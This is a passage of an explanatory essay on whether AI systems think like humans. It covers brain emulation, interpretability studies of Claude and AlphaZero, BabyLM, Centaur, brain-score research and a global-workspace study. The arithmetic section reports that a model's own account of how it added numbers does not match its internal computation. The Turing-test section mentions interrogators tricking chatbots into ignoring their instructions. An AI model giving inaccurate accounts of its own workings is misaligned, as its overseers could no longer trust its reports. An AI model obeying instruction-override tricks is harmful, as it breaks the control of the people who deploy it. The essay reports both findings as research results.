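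The proof connects her task to a puzzle. The puzzle supplies a stream of examples, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that deciding which is true is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe NP-hard problems have no efficient general solution. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, someone could feed it the puzzle's examples as if they were human behaviour, then test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and if it kept failing, the second would be. Her method would therefore solve a problem that presumably has no efficient solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that it cannot exist.

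Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof goes wrong by treating the puzzle's examples "as if they were human behaviour". Dr. Ingenia's method has to work only on human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. For example, people playing chess mostly make legal moves. The puzzle's examples can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle, so failing on the puzzle wouldn't prove that it can't learn human behaviour.

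Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the same reasoning to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition, instead of to human behaviour. The reasoning would then imply that no computer can learn to classify the photographs, although computers have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

A defender could reply that some human behaviour is as hard to learn as the puzzle. A person with pen and paper can follow an encryption procedure whose results look random to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy answers that the procedure may become much easier to learn if the examples include the written steps, and that hiding the key makes the task impossible for an uninteresting reason. He does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible, but his objection still succeeds because it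 shows that van Rooij and colleagues proved something about learning in general, not about learning from people.

Even a correct version of the theorem would concern a different project from brain emulation. Dr. Ingenia sees only what people do and has to search for a program that would do the same, while a team emulating a brain can measure its parts directly. Similarly, a secret key may be practically impossible to work out from coded messages but easy to read from the memory of the machine that encoded them. The diary model failed for a similar reason, since the diary did not contain the memories that its author's brain did.

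Van Rooij and colleagues reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece. They argue that if engineers could model each ability separately and then combine the models, they would have an efficient way to do something already proved intractable. But this assumes that the theorem covers every way of making a mind. It covers only learning from examples of behaviour, so it does not rule out copying neurons and their connections.

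Emulation does require some learning when modellers have to fit the strengths of synapses to recorded activity, which could be very hard for a brain with trillions of synapses. The theorem does not establish how hard, because the modellers would have the brain's wiring and recordings from inside it, while Dr. Ingenia has neither.

### Whether anyone will want one

Emulating a human brain might be possible and still never happen, because other kinds of AI remove the reason to do it. Mapping a human brain would cost at least $120 billion even on optimistic assumptions, and investors who want a machine that does useful work can already buy AI that isn't copied from a brain.

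This is a good argument against building an emulation as a source of labour, but people have other motives. The Allen Institute hopes to use a digital brain to study Alzheimer's disease, test drugs, and run experiments that would be too expensive or impractical with real tissue. Other AI might find the drugs first, or a cheaper digital twin might be good enough for the tests. Emulation would be harder to replace for a neuroscientist who wants to know how brains work, and a language model wouldn't help someone who hopes to upload their own mind.

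AI could also make emulation cheaper, so funders would need less reason to pay for it. Bradley and Saad describe progress on human brains as modest compared with progress in AI, but note that researchers already use AI to clean up brain images and trace neurons. They add that emulation might arrive sooner than current trends suggest if AI greatly increased the supply of skilled research labour.

Opposition could also be an obstacle. Davy Deng told the McGovern Institute that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole brain emulation, while people in Boston give him suspicious looks. Governments might ban human emulation on moral grounds. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, doubts that anyone can stop people from pursuing an idea once they have it, although she hopes they can build guardrails. Her doubt goes too far, since governments have banned some kinds of research on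 humans with reasonable success. But for opposition to prevent human emulation permanently, every government, company and rich enthusiast would have to forgo it indefinitely.

### What the forecasts are worth

Markram's 2009 forecast of a human brain model within ten years was wrong. More recent forecasters have been vaguer. In 2025 Bradley and Saad wrote that detailed human emulations may not be feasible "for decades, if ever". In May 2026 the Allen Institute called it a matter of "when, not if" and estimated a few decades. Alan Jasanoff, who studies the brain at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that given current knowledge it was hard to imagine how anyone could transfer consciousness to a machine, but added "never say never".

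None of this is a survey. A communications specialist wrote the Allen Institute's article to publicise the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, one of whom works there. People who doubt that emulation will ever work have little reason to join such a project. The article's shorter-term forecast, full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish in three to eight years (between 2029 and 2034), is more useful because we can check it fairly soon. If nobody has emulated either animal by 2034, the forecast of a few decades for humans will deserve much less trust.

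Engineers may never emulate a human brain. Nobody yet has a reliable way to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure, and a human emulation probably needs one. But no argument so far has established that emulation is impossible. Nor should we conclude that it will probably never happen, since today's obstacles are a poor guide to what people will be able to do in 200 years. It is more defensible to forecast that nobody will emulate a human brain in the next 20 years, which even most enthusiasts would accept. Nobody can say with much confidence what will happen after that.

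## In what ways do today's AI systems work unlike human minds?

The third step of the argument is that today's powerful AI systems do not think as humans do. It depends on machines that engineers built without copying a brain, because nobody has yet made a machine think like a person by copying one. A language model differs from a person in many ways, but some of these differences are only in its parts or training and need not affect how it thinks.

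### Parts and training

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. A real neuron does far more. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict the spikes of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex. The networks needed five to eight layers of artificial neurons to predict the timing to the millisecond. Comparing the number of neurons in a network with the number in a brain is therefore misleading. But a network can make up for simple units by having more of them, so we can infer little about thinking from this difference.

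The way networks learn is a bigger difference. Language models learn by backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error. Suppose that an input x passes through two connections in a row, with weights w₁ and w₂, so the output is y = w₂ × w₁ × x. If the correct output is t and the error is E = (y − t)², then

∂E/∂w₁ = 2(y − t) × w₂ × x

∂E/∂w₂ = 2(y − t) × w₁ × x

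These are the rates at which the error changes with each weight. If x is 1, w₁ is 2, w₂ is 3 and t is 5, the output is 6, which is too high, and the two rates are 6 and 4. The procedure lowers each weight by a small fraction of its rate. If the fraction is 0.01, the weights become 1.94 and 2.96, and the output falls to about 5.74. Training repeats this step, adjusting billions of weights at once.

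The formula for w₁ contains w₂ because the correction to a connection depends on the strengths of the connections further along. A computer can look these up, but a synapse sends spikes one way and has no known means of transmitting its exact strength back to earlier neurons. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, argued in 1989 that the brain was therefore unlikely to use backpropagation.

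In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues weakened Crick's objection by showing that networks can learn even when errors are sent back through fixed random connections, because the forward weights gradually adjust to suit the random ones. In 2020 Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed that the brain's many feedback connections produce a rough version of backpropagation by nudging the activity of earlier neurons. Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in 2024 for a different principle, in which neurons first settle into the activity they should have had and the synapses then change to preserve it. Deciding between these ideas would require tracking error signals and changing synapses through several stages of a living brain.

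Even if the brain does nothing like backpropagation, people and networks might still arrive at similar ways of thinking, just as two students can learn algebra from very different teachers and end up solving equations the same way. Differences in how people and networks learn are a reason to expect differences in how they think, but researchers have to look for those separately.

A model's weights also usually stay fixed once training ends, while a person's synapses keep changing. The model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but it loses this afterwards unless software saves notes and adds them to later conversations. This lack of lasting change is a handicap in a job that takes months to learn, but it does not make thought inhuman. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, though he could still learn some physical skills.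 He continued to converse and reason, and nobody doubted that he had a human mind.

### A child's share of words

Standard language models train on trillions of words. By the age of five, children have heard about 50 million words and process grammar much as adults do, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). A trillion words is 20,000 times as many.

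A model might need all those words because it has to learn facts, programming and dozens of languages as well as grammar. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, helps to separate these explanations by testing what a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced two main tracks, in which models may train on 10 million or 100 million words. A child who hears 50 million words in five years would hear 10 million in one year and 100 million in ten.

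The usual grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. GPT-2, which like most chatbots' models only predicts the next word, scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

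Models can learn a good deal of grammar from a small amount of text, but they do much worse on the constructions that linguists care about most in this debate. To turn "the girl who is singing is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Moving the first one would give "is the girl who singing is happy?", a mistake that children almost never make. Bazin and colleagues report that small models trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not follow the children's rule. On another test of forming questions, GPT-2 scored barely above chance, and it did no better when trained on 50 million words than on 10 million.

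These models also had advantages over a child. The rules now allow ten passes through the text, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words in total. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that there is no limit on computing. The text also does not have to resemble what children hear. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training data was speech directed at children, and the rest included educational web pages and text written by other AI systems.

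Children also have the advantage of seeing what people are talking about and being able to answer back. Attempts to give models something similar have not helped so far. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no competitor that trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models, and none that learned by interacting with another model beat the best models trained on text alone. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), models trained on dialogue scored at most 56% on BLiMP, compared with 72% for the baseline. These results count against the idea that a few pictures or some conversation would close the gap. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of a childhood spent handling objects and wanting things from people, because no competitor has come close to reproducing one.

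GPT-2 also got the same BLiMP score whether it trained on conversations with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues use this result to draw a stronger conclusion, that the model and infants must be computationally distinct. They argue that infant-like input should have made a difference if the model learned as infants do. But as they acknowledge, linguists disagree about how much speech directed at children matters, and the Tsimane people of Bolivia speak very little to their children. The questions that the models could not form are better evidence of a difference, because children can form them after hearing a similar number of words.

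The linguist Noam Chomsky would attribute the children's success to innate constraints on the grammars they consider. The BabyLM results fit that explanation but do not prove it, because they show only that current networks lack something children have. The missing element could be an inborn bias towards certain grammars, a better way of learning in general, or experience of the world.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

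A difference in learning would matter more to the argument if it led to a difference in what the finished system does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for the steps inside one of its models. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, while it answered simple questions such as "36+59".

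A single artificial neuron in a language model usually does several unrelated jobs, so reading the neurons directly is not much use. The team worked around this in four stages:

1. They trained a substitute for part of the model, in which 30 million "features" replace the ordinary neurons. Few features are active at a time, and many stand for something that a person can recognise.
2. To find out what the arithmetic features do, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums from 0+0 to 99+99 and noted which sums activated each feature.
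3. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer, then discarded those that hardly mattered.
4. They changed some of the features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as predicted.

Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digits. It recognises a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and looks up that their sum ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

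When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers found no sign of it in the model's calculation. They attribute this to the model having learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations of how to carry the one, and it can copy these without access to its own workings.

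The same last-digit feature was also active outside arithmetic questions, when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the right year, 1995. When the team replaced the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. This is good evidence that the feature helps produce the answer.

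The method still gives only a partial view. Lindsey and colleagues found it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even the successful cases capture a small fraction of what happens in the model. The substitute network copies the original imperfectly and does not explain how attention selects which words to use. The model in the example also answered at once, while today's reasoning models often write out their working first. A model that wrote down each digit and carry would be using the school method at least partly, whatever happened inside it at each step.

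People also misreport how they think, so the model's false explanation doesn't prove that it has an alien mind. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they gave plausible reasons, much as the model did, and none of them mentioned the pair's position.

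People don't always add by carrying either. Many would work out 36+59 in their heads as 36+60−1, and most have memorised that 6+9 is 15, just as the model has. People also have a sense of approximate size that is partly separate from exact arithmetic. In 1999 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues taught bilingual volunteers new sums in one language. When tested in their other language, the volunteers were slower at the exact sums but not at the approximate ones. The model is unusual in combining a rough answer with an exact last digit, though this claim covers only one model and one kind of sum. The example shows that a model's explanation can describe a human method when the model used a different one, so its own account is not a reliable guide to how human its thinking is.

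### Unfamiliar ideas in chess

AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, may have developed ideas that people lack. It learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract its unfamiliar ideas and teach them to some of the world's best players.

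They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, represented by a list of numbers v. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves, so the team could compare the line it preferred with worse ones that it had considered. They then looked for the simplest v that was more present in the preferred line:

minimise |v|₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every move t

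Here z⁺(t) is the network's activity at move t of the preferred line and z⁻(t) is its activity at the same point in a worse line. Minimising |v|₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, makes most of those numbers zero. The team also reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero avoided.

Most of the concepts were of no use for teaching. To test each one, the team took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving that concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The team then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activity from human games could account for them just as well as activity from AlphaZero's own games did.

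Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then solved new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied other difficult positions, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and call the study a proof of concept.

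In one puzzle a grandmaster made a natural developing move with his bishop. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop two squares further, to tempt Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up a queen, usually valued at nine points, for a bishop and a knight, valued at six in total, several moves later. Chess players know each part of this plan, but the combination goes against habits that serve them well in most positions. Schut and colleagues suspect that this is the main difference between AlphaZero's play and that of humans, because people learn which ideas belong in which positions and AlphaZero did not learn those associations from them.

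AlphaZero's chess is only partly foreign to humans. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its internal activity, even though nothing in its training encouraged it to play like a person. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers but only 50% to 65% from its deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards "alien" representations. A more mundane possible explanation is that the later layers have to produce a move, which no longer requires a description of the position.

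The grandmaster study offers only limited evidence of inhuman thought because its method selects concepts that another player can learn from a few examples. It therefore finds ideas that people had not used but could. If AlphaZero also uses concepts that no person could learn, they would look like the concepts on which the grandmasters failed to improve, and would be hard to distinguish from meaningless ones.

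### How models group things

Chess is a narrow subject, so comparing everyday concepts may be more informative. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared the internal representations of more than 40 language models with data from 1970s experiments in which people judged how well an item fits a category. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

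The team grouped the items according to the models' representations and measured how well these groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. They did much worse at matching people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. The team measured how close each model's representation of an item, such as "robin", was to its representation of the category, "bird". The correlation between these distances and people's ratings was below 0.2 for most models. BERT, a small model from 2018, reached 0.38 and beat many models a hundred times larger.

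Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more tightly than people do. They score a set of groups by adding two quantities, and a lower total is better. The first is how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is, measured in bits, which is smaller when the groups are fewer and larger. The second is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. The team concludes that models tend towards statistical efficiency, whereas people keep richer categories that help them reason flexibly.

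This conclusion is less secure than the typicality result. The team formed the models' groups with k-means, an algorithm that searches for groups with the smallest average squared distance to the centre, and that distance is half of the score. People didn't create categories such as "furniture" to minimise it, so the human categories were likely to score worse whatever the models were like. The team also found no link between a model's score and its results on a broad test of knowledge, so the kind of efficiency they measured may have little to do with how capable a model is.

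The typicality correlations were weak in the models' first layer, which represents a word before any context has affected it, and generally weaker still in the layers that matched the human categories best. But this result is also limited, because the study measured distances between representations, not the models' answers. A model might still rate robins as more typical birds than penguins when asked, because it can use everything it has learned about birds. The study also could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because it needed access to the models' internal numbers. It is good evidence that the representations in many language models are less organised around typical examples than human concepts are, but it does not establish whether the models reason differently about birds as a result.

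### Errors that people do not make

The most popular evidence that AI thinks differently from people is the mistakes it makes. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make an image-recognition network mislabel it. The following year, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added faint noise to a picture of a panda, and the network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples.

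Language models have their own version of the problem, because their abilities are very uneven. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models write and improve programs, had found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved one of Paul Erdős's open problems more or less by itself. Yet in September 2025, on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, people were right 89% of the time and the best model 13%. In February 2026 a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and several leading models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

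Newer models may soon overcome any particular failure, as happened with the first ARC-AGI puzzles, which were easy for most people and hard for earlier models. But new failures keep turning up, so the models' abilities remain uneven in a way that human abilities usually aren't. For example, a person who could solve an open problem in mathematics could almost certainly read a clock.

Human visual illusions suggest caution about inferring a different way of thinking from a different pattern of errors. In Edward Adelson's 1995 picture of a checkerboard, two squares are exactly the same grey, but one lies in a shadow and looks much lighter. A light meter would not make this mistake. People make it because the visual system estimates the colour of a surface by allowing for the lighting, which normally gives the right answer. Someone who knew only about the error might conclude that human vision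 is defective. To learn what the error reveals about vision, a researcher has to vary the picture, for example by removing the shadow to see whether the illusion disappears.

People also make different errors from one another. In 2015, some people saw the dress in a widely shared photograph as blue and black, while others saw it as white and gold. The usual explanation is that their visual systems did the same kind of calculation but made different assumptions about the light in the room. Different answers therefore need not come from different kinds of thinking.

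In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made adversarial images by altering photographs so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each one with the network's wrong answer. The new labels looked wrong to people. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The patterns added to the pictures, though invisible to people, must therefore carry real information about what the pictures show. The experiment is much more convincing evidence than the panda example that networks and people use different information to recognise images.

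However, images altered to fool neural networks can also influence people. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues designed images to fool several networks at once, and people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second also made more mistakes. In 2023 a Google team let people look at pairs of slightly altered pictures for as long as they liked and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People were somewhat more likely than chance to choose the picture altered to make a network classify it as a cat, even when neither picture contained one.

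The car wash question is weaker evidence of inhuman thought. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer two, even though they know it was Noah. The question is so similar to a familiar one that they give the usual answer. A model may go wrong in much the same way, because questions about walking 50 metres are usually about exercise or convenience. Researchers could test this by changing the wording. People notice the mistake about Moses more often when the wrong name is less similar to Noah, so a model with the same weakness should do better when the question sounds less like an ordinary one about a short trip.

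## In what ways do they resemble human minds?

Shared mistakes are only a small part of the evidence that AI systems resemble human minds. Some systems can now pass for people in conversation, and two neuroscientists who had proposed a theory of how the brain is organised have recognised much of that organisation in a language model.

### Passing for a person

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 284 people play Turing's imitation game. In each round, an interrogator questioned a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes. The researchers sometimes gave two language models, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1, a detailed persona, a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and rarely writes more than a few words. At other times they told the models little more than to seem human. For comparison, they also tested an older model, GPT-4o, and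 ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

| Machine | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 passed by Turing's standard, because interrogators could not reliably pick out the person. But its messages still differed from a person's. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of the games, and they would have done so only about half the time if the two had been indistinguishable.

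The interrogators mostly made small talk, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They did best when they said something bizarre or tried to trick the chatbot into ignoring its instructions. Ignorance was also a good sign of a human, which helps explain why posing as a teenager who claims to know little worked so well. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't be the whole explanation, since the machine had to seem more human than the real person it was compared with. That is fair, but the typical game lasted only eight messages. The test shows that a model can imitate a stranger in a short chat, which is a narrow kind of resemblance to a human mind.

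### Predicting what people choose

Psychology experiments allow a more exact comparison. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a language model to predict what people would do in them, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. The team wrote out 160 experiments as plain text, including everything each participant saw and chose. This gave them more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, left those weights unchanged, and trained a small set of additional ones. The training minimised

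−(1/N) × Σ log p(choice i | everything that came before it)

where N is the number of choices and p is the probability that the model gave to what the person really chose. Lower is better. On participants whom the team had kept out of the training, Centaur scored 0.44 and the original Llama 0.58. The specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments scored 0.56. In other words, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the person's actual choice, compared with about 57% for the specialised models.

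The team then tested Centaur on experiments that differed from those in its training. One changed only the story, so that participants chose between magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another added a third option to a gambling task that had always had two. The last tested logical reasoning, which the training had not covered. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama did in all three, so it had learned more than the answers to particular experiments.

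Predicting a choice is different from explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for producing the choices. The same method would probably work on any data with enough regularity, including data that no human produced.

Other critics looked for cases where Centaur does not behave like a person. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always give the same answer. Centaur often kept choosing as if it had the original instructions, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the record of earlier choices.

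These failures are much like those of the language model trained on a diary, which matched the diary's author until someone asked about a memory the diary left out. Centaur simulates people in experiments well, but it does not appear to share the limits that make people behave as they do. Psychologists can still use it to test their theories. If Centaur predicts a person's choices much better than a theory does, the theory has missed a pattern in those choices.

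### Predicting brain activity

Centaur's training included no brain scans, yet its internal activity predicted people's fMRI signals better than the original Llama's did. Many researchers treat this kind of result as evidence that networks represent things as brains do. They usually get it as follows:

1. They scan people's brains while the people listen to a story.
2. They feed the same words to a language model and record the activity of one layer at each moment t. This is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, x(t).
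3. For each small block of the brain, they look for a list of weights, w, that turns x(t) into the measured signal, y(t). They do this by minimising Σ(y(t) − w·x(t))² + λ|w|², where the second term discourages large weights that would merely fit the noise. They also allow for the fMRI signal lagging several seconds behind the words.
4. They fix the weights, predict the signal for a part of the story that they had left out, and calculate the correlation between the prediction and the real signal.

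Scans are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore estimate the highest possible score, often by checking how well one scan predicts another taken during the same story. If that ceiling is 0.5 and a model scores 0.3, they report that the model reached 60% of the ceiling.

A high score means that a weighted sum of the layer's activity can predict much of the brain's response. A layer can score highly without being organised like a brain, because the regression can use the few numbers that help and ignore thousands that have no counterpart in the brain.

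In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models in this way. The best reached almost 100% of the ceiling on some recordings, and models that were better at predicting the next word tended to score higher. Some models scored fairly well even before training, when their weights were still random.

Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the same recordings in 2024 and found much simpler explanations for a lot of this. Brain signals change slowly, so signals from two moments close together look alike. Earlier researchers had chosen their test moments at random, so most were surrounded by training moments. With that split, a feature that encoded only which moments were close together in time predicted brain signals better than the language models did. When the team tested on whole stretches of text instead, the untrained models did not improve on predictions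 based on a sentence's length and its position in the passage. A network with random weights still passes on such information, and the regression learns to use it.

Trained models did only slightly better than the simple features on those recordings. Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth found better evidence in 2023, using many hours of brain scans and testing their predictions on whole stories they hadn't used to fit them. The predictions improved steadily as the language models grew from 125 million to 30 billion weights. Sentence length is the same for every model, so it can't explain that improvement. Larger language models therefore seem to represent something about meaning that the brain also represents, although some vision models fit the brain less well as they improve.

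### Do all networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which gives a reason to expect such similarities. They argued that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of the world, because pictures and sentences both come from the same reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows on the wall.

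To test this, the team took about 1,000 pictures with captions. They gave the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model, then listed each item's ten nearest neighbours in each. The lists overlap when, for example, the vision network places a photograph of a lake close to one of a river and the language model places their captions close together too. The overlap was larger for better language models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement and chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether this was poor agreement or strong agreement hidden by noise.

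Later results have been mixed. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated representations of text from one model into those of another without using matched examples, which would hardly be possible if the two models arranged their representations very differently. But all their models had learned from text, much of it probably similar. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that some common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks, even if the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. Networks trained on pictures still placed the same items near each other as networks trained on text did, which still supports a weaker version of the hypothesis.

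Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues connected these findings to human brains in 2024. They picked out sentences that different language models represent similarly and others that the models represent differently. The models predicted people's brain responses better for the sentences they represented similarly. This result is more informative than an ordinary brain score because it shows that the features networks share with one another also tend to be shared with people.

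### A workspace for thoughts

People are aware of only a small part of what their brains do. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain contains many specialised processes that work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity and the brain broadcasts it to all these processes. A person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

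Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude. The team, at Anthropic, began with the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it goes on to do so. They calculated

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

h(t) is the activity in one of the network's layers at token t, and h_final(t′) is the activity in the last layer at the same token or a later one. J measures how a small change in the middle of the network affects the words the model goes on to produce, averaged over 1,000 texts. The team used J to find a direction in the network's activity for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activity in the "spider" direction, for instance, makes the model more likely to produce the word "spider" at some point. They call the part of the activity made up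 of a few such directions the J-space.

These directions are connected with speech by construction, but they can also affect how the model reaches an answer. When the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-space, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the team replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

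Another experiment separated deliberate reasoning from routine processing. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Suppressing the most active J-space directions had a similarly selective effect. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, but it failed at almost all questions that required an unspoken intermediate step. It did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the steps in its J-space.

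The J-space also has some of the structure that the theory predicts. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the network's activity, and later parts of the network amplify it more than they amplify other activity. It also has a small capacity, and held only about six words at a time when the model read a list of unrelated words.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) presents three outside views that Anthropic invited. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped work out how neurons might form a workspace, call the finding a landmark. They had asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters human awareness. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model artificial blends of two country names. Early layers represented each country in proportion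 to its share of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activity settled on one country or the other.

In his commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports reproducing the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, another company's model, which matters because Anthropic was studying its own product. He also considered a simpler explanation, that the model has a general idea of Frenchness covering both France and Paris, so swapping the country would swap its capital directly. In Claude, swapping the intermediate step worked earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which counts against that explanation. But on some of the prompts Nanda tried in Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well.

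In a more cautious commentary, four researchers on AI consciousness, most of them at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, accept that the model has a privileged set of representations but doubt that the evidence yet shows a single, unified workspace. The method selects directions that strongly influence the model's output, so it would find them even if each worked by a separate mechanism. The best reply would be to explain how information gets into the J-space, which nobody can do yet.

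Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has experiences. They also do not claim to have found the whole architecture that the theory describes, since they did not identify separate specialised processes. Signals in a brain loop back to earlier areas and can sustain a thought, while those in a language model pass through the layers once for each token. The J-space is therefore evidence that the two systems use information in similar ways, but little evidence that their mechanisms are similar.

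### Character

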